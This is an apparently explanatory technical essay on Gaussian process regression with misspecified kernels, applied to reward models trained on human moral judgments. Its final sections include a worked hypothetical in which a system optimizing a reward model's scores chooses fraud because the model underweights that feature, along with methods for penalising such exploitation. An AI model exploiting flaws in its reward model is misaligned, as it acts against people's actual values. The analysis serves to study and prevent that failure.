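Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* seems to contradict the result for kernels that are too smooth. The student and teacher have different kernels, as in Wynn and colleagues' argument, but the teacher's examples are noisy. In one dimension, the squared error of a student smoother than its teacher eventually falls as n^(−(2m₀−1)/(2m)). The exponent moves closer to zero as m grows, so extra smoothness slows learning.

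The difference arises because Sollich keeps σ² fixed as examples accumulate, while Wang and Jing lower it. Putting a fixed σ² into Wang and Jing's error bound gives Sollich's exponent exactly. The table shows how many times more judgments a learner needs to cut its typical error to a tenth, in one dimension with m₀ = 2.

| Assumed smoothness m | σ² fixed | σ² tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 460 |
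| 2 | 460 | 460 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 460 |
| 4 | 215,000 | 460 |

A squared-exponential student does worst when σ² is fixed, because its eigenvalues fall so fast that extra data hardly moves the cut-off. Its error falls only as a power of the logarithm of n. By the rough accounting above, a student with 100 judgments would need more than 10⁴⁰ judgments to cut its error to a tenth. Sollich warns of very slow learning with this popular kernel when the true function is rougher than the user assumed.

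Even this can be repaired in principle. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) proves that a squared-exponential kernel with a fixed length scale reaches the optimal rate for functions of finite smoothness, if the regularization shrinks at the right rate. The schedule for Matérn kernels doesn't work here, because σ² has to shrink faster than any power of n to reach the same cut-off.

Such tiny values also remove the protection that assumed noise gives against near-duplicate cases, which can make K almost singular and therefore hard to invert numerically. Practitioners add noise to K partly to prevent this.

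Developers can change the length scale instead of the noise. *Posterior contraction rates for banded approximations of Gaussian processes* (2026) describes this remedy for Matérn priors whose smoothness doesn't match the function's. Adjusting the length scale as data accumulate moves the cut-off much as changing σ² does, and restores the optimal rate.

### How far to trust the rates

Wang and Jing checked their rates on simulated functions over an interval, with between 20 and 150 evenly spaced cases. For m₀ = 2 and m = 3, the squared error fell with an exponent of 0.77, against a predicted 0.75. For m₀ = 3 and m = 2, with σ² fixed, the exponent was 0.79, again against a predicted 0.75. A matched kernel would have had 0.83, so this run doesn't show clearly how much a rough kernel slows the fall in error. Sollich's simulations also fit the theory but cover too few sample sizes to determine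 the exponents precisely.

Rates also leave out constant factors. Wang and Jing still advise choosing a smoothness close to the true one, because the constant can be large when the chosen and true smoothness are far apart. With a few hundred judgments, this constant may matter more than the exponent in the rate.

The right schedule for σ² depends on m₀, which the learner doesn't know. Developers can try several values and compare predictions on held-out judgments, but the theorems don't guarantee that this finds the right one. Sollich left open how well this tuning protects against a kernel of the wrong form.

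The proofs for smooth kernels also assume evenly spread cases, with no large gaps and no pairs much closer than the rest. In Wang and Jing's bound, one term grows as the distance between the two closest judged cases shrinks, and it grows faster the more m exceeds m₀. Randomly drawn cases and sets of comparisons full of near-identical answers don't meet the spacing condition. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) extends optimal rates to more settings where the true function is too rough for the kernel, but still requires a condition linking the function's roughness to the kernel.

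### Plateaus and over-fitting peaks

Assuming too little noise can do more harm than a moderate error in smoothness. Sollich found that when the assumed noise σ² is far below the true noise, a mismatched student's error first falls and then levels off at a plateau whose height is proportional to the true noise. The student fits the noise in the judgments, so each new judgment adds about as much error as it removes.

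The plateau ends once the student's own estimate of its error drops below σ². For an exponential kernel in one dimension, assuming a tenth as much noise makes the plateau last about ten times as long. If the student assumes no noise, the plateau never ends, because a Gaussian process with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues can fit any number of noisy judgments perfectly without learning the true function.

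Wang and Jing's rates avoid this problem because their theorems require σ² to stay above a multiple of n^(1−2m/d). In one dimension, Sollich's plateaus begin at the same boundary. The tuned schedule n^(1−m/m₀) always stays above this boundary, though it can fall towards zero.

Before the plateau, the error can rise as judgments accumulate, producing what Sollich calls over-fitting maxima. The easiest case to understand is a student that learns a fixed number of patterns and assumes little noise. When it has about as many judgments as patterns, it has just enough freedom to match every score exactly, but doing so often takes extreme weights. More judgments then average out the noise, and the error falls again.

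### Learning in stages when cases have many features

Actions differ in many ways at once, so a single dimension represents them poorly. Sollich also studied cases described by d yes/no features, which for actions could include whether the owner agreed or whether money changed hands. The kernels depend only on how many features two cases share, so they treat all features alike. Their eigenfunctions are the effects of single features, then of pairs, then of triples, and so on.

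When d is large, the student learns these groups in stages. It needs on the order of d judgments to learn the effects of single features, and on the order of d(d − 1)/2 to learn the effects of pairs. With 30 features, there are 30 single effects, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A rule such as "taking something is wrong unless the owner agreed" involves a pair, so a student with 60 judgments might learn that taking things is usually bad but not that consent makes it acceptable.

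Between stages, the error plateaus at the variance of the effects the student hasn't learned yet. In the limit of many features, this plateau is the same for every student kernel of this kind that includes the relevant effects. Matching the true smoothness doesn't lower it, and the error falls only when there are enough judgments for the next stage.

The kernel matters more during the transitions. Until the student can learn the pairs, their effects act as extra noise in its estimates of single features. The student's kernel allows for this noise, because the variance it assigns to pairs and higher combinations adds to σ². A rough kernel assigns them a lot of variance, so it protects the student even if σ² is small. A smooth kernel assigns them little, so if σ² is also small, the error can peak at one stage after another. In Sollich's simulations with ten features and a true noise variance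 of 1, a squared-exponential student that assumed far too little noise had up to three peaks.

*Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* found a similar pattern, in which error alternates between falling faster and falling slower as the number of judgments grows relative to the number of features. A developer who sees no improvement after doubling the data therefore can't conclude that the model has learned all it can.

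### When a wrong prior predicts as well as the right one

Error can fall at the optimal rate and still stay, say, 30% above that of the correct prior. The statistician Michael Stein showed that this gap disappears completely if the true and assumed Gaussian processes are equivalent, which means roughly that nobody could tell them apart with certainty, even with an endless supply of exact values.

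Equivalence is more than necessary. Doubling every covariance produces a process that isn't equivalent to the original, yet with exact observations the predictions are identical, because the factor of two cancels between k∗ and the inverse of K. Kirchner and Bolin (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for asymptotically optimal linear prediction of random fields*, found the exact requirements. The ratio of the wrong prior's mean squared error to the right prior's tends to 1, uniformly over everything one might predict, if and only if three conditions hold:

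1. The two kernels give a finite size ‖f‖ to the same functions, and the sizes agree to within constant factors. It follows that for any weighted sum of values, such as the difference between two scores, the assumed variance lies between fixed multiples of the true variance.
2. The error in the prior mean has a finite size under the true kernel. With a Matérn kernel, a prior mean that is one point too high everywhere passes this test. A prior mean that wrongly drops by a point for thefts above $50 fails, because the kernel's functions can't jump.
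3. For some positive constant a, the operator C^(−1/2) C̃ C^(−1/2) − aI is compact, where C and C̃ are the true and assumed covariance operators and I is the identity. In words, the assumed variance may be wrong by a common factor a, and any further disagreement must fade away for finer and finer patterns.

When the two kernels share their eigenfunctions, the only requirement on the kernel is that the ratio of the assumed eigenvalue to the true one must approach a positive constant as the patterns get finer. The assumed eigenvalues can be badly wrong for the first hundred patterns, or even the first million, because dense data will correct for the error there, but the remaining ones must decay at the same rate as the true ones.

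For Matérn kernels, this means that only the smoothness has to match. The variance and the length scale can both be wrong, although the learner's error bars may then be wrong by a constant factor. An exponential kernel in one dimension shows why the length scale stops mattering as judged cases get closer together. Suppose a new case lies midway between two judged cases, people's scores are exact, and the learner's length scale is ten times too long. If each judged case is one true length scale away, the right weights are 0.324 each and the learner uses 0.498, which raises its mean squared error by 9%. If each is a tenth of a true length scale away, the right weights are 0.4975 and the learner uses 0.49998, which raises the error by only 0.02%, because both priors give nearly the average of the two neighbours' scores.

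*Equivalence of measures and asymptotically optimal linear prediction for Gaussian random fields* (Bolin and Kirchner, 2021) extends the result to a class of Matérn-like processes whose behaviour varies from place to place. The assumed smoothness must again match the true smoothness, but the local length scale may be wrong, subject to conditions at the boundary of the region. The rates of variation in different directions must also be right up to a common factor, so the result doesn't cover a kernel that weights the wrong features.

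*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) also concludes that assuming the wrong smoothness leaves an excess error that denser data don't remove. Allowing for uncertainty in the kernel's other parameters doesn't remove it either. But the paper extends this conclusion to every pair of processes that could be distinguished with certainty from exact data, which is too broad, as the example of doubled covariances shows.

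These results don't conflict with Wang and Jing's. Kirchner and Bolin require the error ratio to reach 1 for every possible prediction, and they assume exact observations, so there is no noise parameter to tune. Wang and Jing require only that the average error over the region falls at the best rate.

### Why the reassurance is limited

Dense data can correct a prior only in the regions they cover. Kirchner and Bolin's theorem requires the best predictor's error to tend to zero for everything one might predict. For point observations, this means that judged cases must accumulate around every possible new case. Their argument for this uses a predictor that copies the score of the nearest judged case. As that case gets closer, its similarity to the new case approaches 1 and the copying error tends to zero. The theorem therefore compares priors in a setting where even copying the nearest case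 would eventually work.

Such settings are rare in human values. Kirchner and Bolin assume that cases form a connected space, where one can move between any two cases in arbitrarily small steps. Sums of money nearly fit this assumption, but descriptions of actions don't obviously fit it. There may be no case between "borrow a bicycle after asking" and "borrow a bicycle without asking", and no number of further judgments about the first would settle the second.

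Even in a suitable space, the number of judgments needed soon becomes too large to collect. Sanz-Alonso and Yang (2023), in *Gaussian Process Regression under Computational and Epistemic Misspecification*, measure coverage by the fill distance, the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest judged case. With exact observations and a Matérn kernel, they bound the error by a power of this distance, and the exponent depends on the smoothness of the truth or the kernel, whichever is less smooth. *Multilevel Gaussian Processes with Applications to Inverse Problems* (2026) also ties the error to how finely the judged cases cover the region.

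With d features, halving the fill distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many cases, which is twice as many for one feature, about a thousand times for ten, and about a billion times for thirty. Wang and Jing's rates also slow as features are added. For functions that can be differentiated once, like those in the one-dimensional example, a tenfold cut in error takes 460 times the data with one feature and about 460 million times with ten, even when the assumed smoothness is exactly right.

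A kernel that ignores irrelevant features would reduce the number of dimensions to cover, but the learner would then depend on having chosen the right features. And however many thefts of $1 to $100 have been judged, a theft of $10,000 is still far from all of them.

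## Length scale and prior mean outside the judged range

A learner whose length scale is ten times too long can still predict almost perfectly among densely judged cases. Its predictions outside that range depend heavily on the length scale and the prior mean, and judgments inside the range reveal little about either. A reward model can therefore pass every check on thefts of $1 to $100 while its score for a theft of $10,000 depends on untested assumptions.

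### How far a judgment reaches

The exponential kernel, exp(−d/ℓ), makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that cases lie on a line, people's scores are exact, and a new case lies a distance h beyond the last judged one, which has score y. Similarities under this kernel multiply along the line, so k∗ is e^(−h/ℓ) times the last case's row of K. All the earlier judged cases drop out, leaving

prediction = m + e^(−h/ℓ)(y − m)

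Here m is the prior mean, not the smoothness, as it was in the previous section. The table compares this prediction with the prediction midway between two judged cases 0.1 apart. All the judged scores are 2, m is 0 and h is 1.

| Length scale ℓ | Midway between two cases | Beyond the last case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.998 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.999 | 1.21 |

The fourfold change in length scale alters the prediction between the cases by less than 0.5% but multiplies the prediction beyond them by about 4.5.

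A wide gap between judged cases affects predictions in much the same way as the edge of the judged range. If the two judged cases are 4 apart instead of 0.1, the predictions midway between them are 0.07, 0.53 and 1.30.

Assuming too long a length scale can make predictions worse than ignoring the judgment, while assuming too short a length scale makes too little use of it. Let the amplitude A, the prior variance of each score, be 1. If the true length scale is 0.5 and the learner assumes 2, its expected squared error at h = 1 is 1.20, whereas predicting the prior mean would give 1. The learner is also overconfident, because its posterior variance is only 0.63. If the two length scales are swapped, the expected error is 0.85, compared with 0.63 under the correct prior, and the learner overstates its uncertainty, with a posterior variance of 0.98. *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified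 Gaussian Process Models* (Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche, 2018) derives an upper bound on the true error in this situation, but users must first specify a set of kernels and parameter ranges that contains the true ones.

The amplitude A affects the predicted scores only when the judged scores are noisy. If the noise has variance σ², a single judgment moves the predicted score for that case by a fraction A/(A + σ²) of the difference between the judged score and the prior mean. The amplitude also determines the uncertainty far from the data, where the posterior variance approaches A.

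The kernel's smoothness also matters more outside the judged range. Suppose two judged cases half a length scale apart have scores of 1 and 2, and the prior mean m is 0. Half a length scale beyond the second case, the squared-exponential kernel continues the rise and predicts 2.36, while the exponential kernel predicts 1.21. Three length scales beyond the second case, both predictions have almost returned to the prior mean, at 0.05 and 0.10 respectively.

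### Where the prior mean takes over

The next table varies the prior mean and keeps the length scale at 1. The judged scores are again 2.

| Prior mean | Midway, cases 0.1 apart | 1 beyond | 3 beyond | 5 beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.995 | −0.53 | −1.80 | −1.97 |
| 0 | 1.998 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Five length scales outside the judged range, the prediction is almost equal to the prior mean. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) calls this behaviour mean-reversion and illustrates it with fifteen noisy points from a sloping, wavy curve. Far from those points, a GP with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior mean of zero, whatever the curve does.

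Reverting to the prior mean can produce absurd scores for moral judgments. Suppose people gave a theft of $100 a score of −2, the prior mean is zero, and the length scale corresponds to a tenfold increase in the sum. The learner then gives a theft of $10,000 a score of −0.27, which implies that it is much less bad than a theft of $100. Further judgments on thefts below $100 would hardly help. A prior mean that falls as the sum rises would give a more sensible score, but whoever chooses the prior has to know that it should fall.

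Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, measured how much such knowledge helps predict the masses of atomic nuclei. They trained GPs on three quarters of the 2,353 nuclei in their 2012 dataset and tested them on the rest. They also tested extrapolation on more recently measured nuclei with more or fewer neutrons than any nucleus of the same element in the 2012 data. One GP had a constant prior mean. Another, with the same type of kernel, used a textbook formula for nuclear masses as its prior mean, with coefficients fitted to the data. On the ordinary test set, the typical error was 197 keV (a unit of energy) with the constant mean, 4% more than the 189 keV with the formula. In extrapolation, it was 507 keV with the constant mean, 43% more than the 355 keV with the formula.

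Rozalén Sarmiento and colleagues conclude that the mean function is the most important part of the prior in extrapolation. But in their results, a good mean doesn't make up for an unsuitable kernel. Two GPs that used the formula as their mean but had different kernels had extrapolation errors of 520 and 776 keV, worse than the GP with a constant mean and the better kernel.

The posterior variance doesn't depend on the prior mean, so for a given kernel and noise level, a learner with a very inaccurate prior mean has the same error bars as one with an excellent prior mean.

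### What a cautious default would cost

If the prior mean decides the score of unfamiliar actions, developers could set it low. *What do you Mean?* (2020) compares constant means equal to the lowest, the average and the highest value seen so far. For judged scores that run from −2 to 2 and average zero, these would give a completely unfamiliar action −2, 0 or 2. The argument for the lowest mean is that a system that picks the highest-scoring action tends to find actions whose scores are too high. A low mean keeps an action from being chosen merely because nobody has judged anything like it.

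A cautious system loses the benefit of every good action it rejects. Suppose that, compared with a familiar alternative, an unfamiliar action gains 1 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad. Refusing all such actions is better than taking them all unless more than about 95% are good. If a bad action loses only 1, refusing is better only when fewer than half are good. The right default depends on both the stakes and how common bad actions are, so one constant can't suit both a chatbot's choice of metaphor and its advice on drug doses.

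A low default also affects cases close to the approved ones. With a prior mean of −2 and an approved action at 2, the score turns negative 0.69 length scales away. If the length scale is too short, the learner gives negative scores to everything except near-copies of approved actions. When every available action is unfamiliar, including in an emergency, a constant default can hardly rank them. And if people judge only what the system does, they never judge the actions it always avoids, so errors in those actions' scores aren't corrected.

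For reward models that learn only from comparisons, lowering a constant prior mean doesn't change which answers are chosen, because it lowers every score, judged or not, by the same amount. An unfamiliar answer still scores the prior mean, m, which is typically below the scores of answers people preferred and above those of answers they rejected. Making the model more cautious about unfamiliar answers therefore requires a prior mean that varies between cases or a separate penalty for uncertainty.

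In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty for reward uncertainty. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse than the reward model predicts, but who is penalized, with strength β, for departing from the model's distribution over rewards. If that distribution is Gaussian, the cautious score is the predicted reward minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance. By default, they set β to the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original language model.

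In the example with ℓ = 1, A = 1 and m = 0, setting β to 0.5 lowers the score midway between the judged cases only from 1.998 to 1.948. One unit beyond the last case, it lowers the score from 0.74 to −0.13. The penalty mostly affects scores outside the judged range, while a low constant mean is less selective. But the penalty depends on the same length scale as the prediction. For length scales of 0.5 and 2, the penalised scores beyond the last case are −0.71 and 0.58, which are further apart than the original predictions.

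The theory doesn't require developers to be cautious, because a different derivation by Hahami and colleagues, which averages over the possible rewards without an adversary, adds the same variance term instead of subtracting it. The variance is also hard to estimate, since an estimate from five reward models has a typical relative error of about 71%. When the models' scores fall into two clusters and β is small, the penalty can push an answer's score below the lowest score any of them gave it.

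*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a trained reward model to give low scores to answers from a system optimized for high scores, while still requiring the model to fit the human preferences. This lowers scores where the system is likely to exploit them and largely preserves how the model ranks the answers people compared.

### Decisions that a slightly different kernel reverses

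A fourfold change in length scale is large, and smaller errors might be harmless. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* by searching for the smallest change to a kernel that would reverse a decision. When similarity should depend only on the separation between cases, they let the weight of each wave in the kernel vary by up to a fraction ε and raised ε until the decision flipped. For other problems, they used a small neural network to stretch and compress the space of cases.

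Stephenson and colleagues then asked whether a user could just as reasonably have chosen the altered kernel. They plotted functions drawn from both priors, using the same random numbers so that any visible difference comes from the kernels. They also measured the distance between the two priors at the training cases and compared it with the distances produced by refitting the original kernel's parameters to resampled data. If the altered kernel passes these checks, they call the decision non-robust.

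The synthetic example has 24 data points and a squared-exponential kernel, and the decision changes if the prediction moves by 0.01. At x = 6.25, outside the data, a kernel whose random functions looked identical to the original's was enough to change the decision. At x = 2.0, among dense data, the decision changed only with a kernel whose functions had visibly smaller peaks and troughs, and this kernel failed both checks.

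In the heart-rate example, a GP forecasts a patient's heart rate an hour and a half after the last reading, and a hospital alarm goes off if the forecast's 95th percentile reaches 130 beats per minute. For a patient whose heart rate was rising, changing the wave weights by up to 24% triggered the alarm, and the altered kernel passed both checks. For another patient, whose heart rate was below 80 and falling, only a noticeably different kernel triggered it. So whether extrapolation is fragile also depends on how close the forecast is to the threshold.

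Stephenson and colleagues also revisited a well-known forecast of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, based on data up to 2003. The level reached 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above the forecast. A slightly altered kernel that kept the seasonal cycle predicted a peak of 415 for that year. This shows that the data and the stated prior beliefs were compatible with the actual level, despite the original forecast's narrow error bars. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted that level, because the researchers searched for a kernel that would match the known outcome.

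The last experiment classified handwritten digits with a GP trained on 1,000 images. For each of 1,000 test images, Stephenson and colleagues found a separate altered kernel that changed the predicted digit. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so similarity in kind to the judged cases didn't protect the predictions when each image had 784 pixels. But the only check they used here, the distance check, compares the priors only at the training images. It can't detect a change that affects only one test image's similarities to the training images, which could be enough to change its predicted label.

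The method can show that a decision is fragile, but it can't prove that a decision is robust, because the search may miss a kernel that would reverse it. A finding of fragility also depends on how users measure the distance between priors. With two of the alternative measures that Stephenson and colleagues tried, the altered kernels in the synthetic and heart-rate examples no longer counted as close enough to the originals. The results for carbon dioxide and digits held under every measure.

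### Why more judgments in the same range don't settle it

Developers usually estimate the length scale from the data, but denser data in the same range may never determine it. Zhang, in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics* (2004), proved this for Matérn kernels in up to three dimensions. Even with infinitely many exact scores from a bounded region, no method can reliably recover the amplitude A or the length scale ℓ. The data can determine only A/ℓ^(2ν), where ν is 1/2 for the exponential kernel and 3/2 for the once-differentiable Matérn kernel.

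Under an exponential kernel with variance A and length scale ℓ, the scores of two cases a small distance d apart differ with variance 2A(1 − e^(−d/ℓ)), which is nearly 2dA/ℓ. Denser judgments within a fixed region provide more of these differences, so they determine the ratio A/ℓ more precisely. Estimating A and ℓ separately requires comparisons over distances of about ℓ or more, and the region has room for only a few independent ones. Judging more cases in between measures the same large-scale variation more precisely but adds no new independent comparisons at that scale.

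The same approximation shows why knowing A/ℓ is enough for interpolation. Midway between two judged cases a distance d apart, the posterior variance is nearly dA/(2ℓ), and the prediction is nearly the average of their scores. Beyond the last judged case, A and ℓ matter separately. The table uses three pairs of values from Zhang's simulations, with m = 0 and judged cases on a line, each with a score of 2.

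| Amplitude, length scale | A/ℓ | Variance midway, cases 0.02 apart | Prediction 0.2 beyond | Variance 0.2 beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 2, 0.4 | 5 | 0.050 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 1.8, 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 1.21 | 1.14 |

The first two priors give nearly the same predictions between the judged cases, but outside that range they differ in both the score and its uncertainty. Held-out cases from inside the range would not help a developer choose between them.

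Zhang's simulations on a square show the effect with realistic amounts of data. When the true length scale was 0.3, going from 125 to 289 cases reduced the spread of the A/ℓ estimates by 42%, but the spread of the length-scale estimates by only 9%. With 289 cases, the middle 90% of the length-scale estimates still ran from 0.16 to 0.54. Under the one-dimensional formula, 15% of the last surprise would carry over to a case 0.3 beyond the edge with a length scale of 0.16, and 57% with 0.54, compared with 37% for the true length scale.

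With exact scores, a kernel of the right smoothness eventually predicts as well as the true one inside the region, whatever its amplitude and length scale. The combination A/ℓ^(2ν) matters for the error bars. *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics* (Kaufman and Shaby, 2011) corrects a common reading of Zhang's result, that interpolation works because the data identify this combination.

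Kaufman and Shaby also found that the harm from a wrong length scale can take many cases to fade. In one of their simulations with a once-differentiable Matérn kernel, a length scale five times too long raised the mean squared error by 4% with 400 cases and by 1% with 1,600. A length scale five times too short raised it by 487% with 400 cases and by 322% with 1,600. With 400 cases in the unit square, neighbours are about 0.05 apart, and under the shortened kernel the correlation falls to 0.05 at a distance of 0.06. Much of the space between judged cases then behaves as if it were outside the range. Estimating the length scale from the data avoided nearly all of this loss, but an estimate good enough for interpolation can still be too uncertain for extrapolation.

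Actions have more than three features, and the theorem changes in higher dimensions. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) reports that data from a fixed region can identify both parameters in five or more dimensions. Bolin and Kirchner showed that, in their version of the model, different parameters also give distinguishable processes in four dimensions. Two kernels with the same A/ℓ^(2ν) differ less and less at higher frequencies, but in four or more dimensions the number of waves grows quickly enough with frequency to make the difference detectable. This helps little in practice, because nobody could collect enough judgments to fill such a region densely.

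Widening the range is more promising. Zhang notes that both parameters of an exponential kernel can be estimated reliably if the region grows as data accumulate, but not if it stays fixed. That result assumes that one kernel describes the whole range, and moral judgments might change more abruptly for large sums than for small ones. Even so, a few judgments on thefts of $1,000 and $100,000 should reveal more about the length scale than thousands more below $100, and the model could then interpolate the score for a theft of $10,000 instead of extrapolating it.

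## Which features the kernel weights most

Judgments of larger thefts teach a reward model how much the sum matters, but they teach it little about a feature to which the kernel gives little weight. The model needs a great many judgments to learn how much people care about such a feature, and until it has them, its predictions are worst where the feature is present. These errors may have little effect until the mix of cases changes, as in the earlier example where frauds were rare in training.

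### The order in which a kernel learns its patterns

When judged cases are spaced evenly around a circular track, the learner shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on the wave's weight and the assumed noise σ². Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a counterpart for any kernel and for a random choice of judged cases. Given P judged cases, the learner recovers on average a fraction

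Pη / (Pη + κ)

of a pattern with eigenvalue η. The number κ takes the place of σ² and solves the equation

κ = σ² + Σ ηκ/(Pη + κ),

where the sum runs over all the kernel's patterns. The fraction κ/(Pη + κ) is the part of a pattern that the learner hasn't recovered, and η is the pattern's prior variance. So κ is the assumed noise plus the prior variance of everything still unlearned. Unlearned patterns count as noise, as they did in Sollich's learning curves. With no judgments, κ equals σ² plus the whole prior variance, and it falls towards σ² as judgments accumulate.

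With 100 judgments and κ = 1, the learner has recovered 98% of a pattern with η = 0.5 but only 9% of one with η = 0.001. It has recovered half of a pattern when the number of judgments, P, equals κ/η. If κ stayed at 1, that would take 2 judgments for the first pattern and 1,000 for the second.

Bordelon and colleagues show that each further judgment cuts the error by a larger percentage in patterns the kernel weights heavily than in those it weights lightly. Late in training, the squared error left in a pattern is proportional to (a/η)², where a is the pattern's size in people's actual values and η is the kernel's weight on it. If two patterns are the same size in people's values but one has a hundredth of the other's weight, its remaining squared error is 10,000 times as large.

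The formulas also predicted the errors of neural networks. Training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, and Bordelon and colleagues compared the learning curves predicted for this kernel with those of finite networks. As the theory predicted, a four-layer network with 500 units per layer learned quadratic patterns only after more than 200 cases and made no progress on fourth-degree patterns at any sample size they tried.

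### Easy and hard values

A value is easy to learn when most of it lies in patterns the kernel weights heavily. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment and measure it with C(ρ), the share of the target function's variance that comes from the ρ patterns the kernel weights most. If two targets have the same kernel and the same mix of cases, and one has a higher C(ρ) at every ρ, the learner's relative error on that target is lower for any number of noise-free judgments.

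In an example with handwritten digits, the kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s, but C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the error fell faster too. Comparing two kernels on one target is harder, because the eigenvalues and C(ρ) both change.

With few judgments, the patterns the kernel weights most heavily matter most, whereas Kirchner and Bolin's result for densely judged cases depends on the patterns it weights least. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* studies how groups of neurons represent stimuli. It shows that performance with small samples depends on the top eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and that a kernel with non-differentiable functions can outperform a smooth one if it suits the task better.

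Common kernels give the heaviest weights to the features that vary most in the data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studies rotation-invariant kernels, which include the exponential and squared-exponential kernels. Their eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the data's principal directions, the uncorrelated directions along which cases vary. A polynomial of degree k has a weight of about c_k times the product of the variances of its directions, counting a variance twice if its direction is squared. Only the constants c_k depend on the kernel.

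Suppose actions are described by numerical features, where description length has variance 1 and the owner's consent has variance 0.01. Length on its own then has weight c₁ and consent has weight 0.01c₁, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many judgments to learn the effect of consent. A rule that combines two features of variance 0.01 has weight 0.0001c₂. Replacing one rotation-invariant kernel with another changes c₁ and c₂, but length still outweighs consent by a hundred to one. Changing that ratio requires rescaling the features, and the variances don't show which features people care about.

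Karkada and colleagues prove their approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It also held well on three real image datasets, where they predicted learning curves from the data's covariance matrix and a polynomial breakdown of the target. On one of these datasets, ordinary neural networks, which can adapt their internal features unlike a fixed kernel, learned the polynomials in the same order. These tests covered images, so text descriptions of actions may behave differently.

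### Rare in training, prominent in use

A change in the mix of cases changes how much each unlearned pattern costs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average squared error when the learner trains on one mix and faces another. With the terms grouped for easier reading, it is

error = Σ Oᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ + [γ′/(1 − γ)] (ε² + Σ rᵢ²)

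The quantity rᵢ = aᵢκ/(Pηᵢ + κ) is the part of pattern i that the learner hasn't recovered. It depends on the training mix but not on the new mix.

Oᵢⱼ, an entry of the overlap matrix, is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the new mix. In the training mix, every diagonal entry is 1, and every other entry is 0 because the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated there. A diagonal entry of 10 means a pattern is ten times as prominent in the new mix, measured by its mean square. An off-diagonal entry shows whether two patterns now tend to occur together, in which case their errors can add or cancel.

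The first sum is the bias, the error in the prediction averaged over all possible sets of P judged cases. The rest is variance, which comes from noise in the judgments and from which cases people happened to judge. The true noise variance is ε², which may differ from σ². The number γ is the sum of the squared recovered fractions divided by P, and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. Variance therefore rises when well-learned patterns become more prominent, because the learner's estimates of them contain some noise.

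In the two-pattern example above, with P = 100 and κ = 1, if the pattern with η = 0.001 has coefficient 0.3, the unrecovered part is 0.27, which gives a squared error of 0.074 from bias alone. When new situations make that pattern ten times more prominent, this error rises to 0.74. If the other pattern has coefficient 1 and stays as prominent as before, the learner accounts for 93% of the mean square of people's values in training conditions but only 61% in the new ones. If there are no other patterns and the judgments have noise variance 1, the variance term adds only about 0.01 to the error in both training and new conditions.

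Suppose the lightly weighted pattern is non-zero only for frauds, which make up 5% of cases in training and 50% in use. A coefficient of 0.3 then means that fraud lowers an action's true score by 1.34 points, but the learner deducts only 0.12. Its error on each fraud is the same in training and in use, but frauds are ten times as common in use.

A larger share of frauds among the judged cases would reduce the error even without more judgments. The eigenvalue η depends on how often frauds occur, so it would rise to 0.01 if they made up half of the 100 judged cases. With κ still at 1, the learner would then recover half of the effect, and the error in use would fall from 0.74 to 0.225.

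The formula treats the new mix as fixed in advance, but a system that picks high-scoring actions helps determine its own mix. Suppose fraud brings a benefit worth 0.5 points, and the learner has fully learned that benefit. Relative to doing nothing, people would give the fraud a net score of −0.84, but the learner gives it +0.38. A system that follows the learner's scores would choose fraud, so the underweighted pattern becomes prominent partly because the learner underweights it.

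### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

New situations can also make predictions better, even if no pattern becomes less prominent in the overlap matrix. For example, two patterns that each have an unrecovered part of 0.27 have a total error of 0.15. If their overlap in the new mix is 0.5, the total rises to 0.22, but if it is −0.5, the errors partly cancel and the total falls to 0.07.

Canatar and colleagues searched for helpful and harmful shifts using 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained on a uniform mix of the images and used their formula to adjust how often each image appeared in the test, once to lower the predicted error and once to raise it. Images that were common in the helpful mix were rare in the harmful one. The predicted learning curves closely matched those of both kernel regression and a trained network with 2,000 units per layer.

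The helpful mix is less reassuring than it sounds because, as the search continued, the test concentrated on the single image where the learner's error was smallest. A shift towards easy cases lowers the average error without improving any prediction. Another experiment added noise to the images and kept those that the learner now misclassified. The helpful mix gave these images little probability, much less than the harmful mix did.

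Canatar and colleagues then fixed the test mix and optimized the training mix. When they optimized for 30 training images, the best mix put almost all its weight on about 30 images near the centre of their class. This gave a lower error than sampling all the images equally. But once the number of training images exceeded the number the mix was optimized for, the error levelled off, and a mix designed for few images could do worse than equal sampling.

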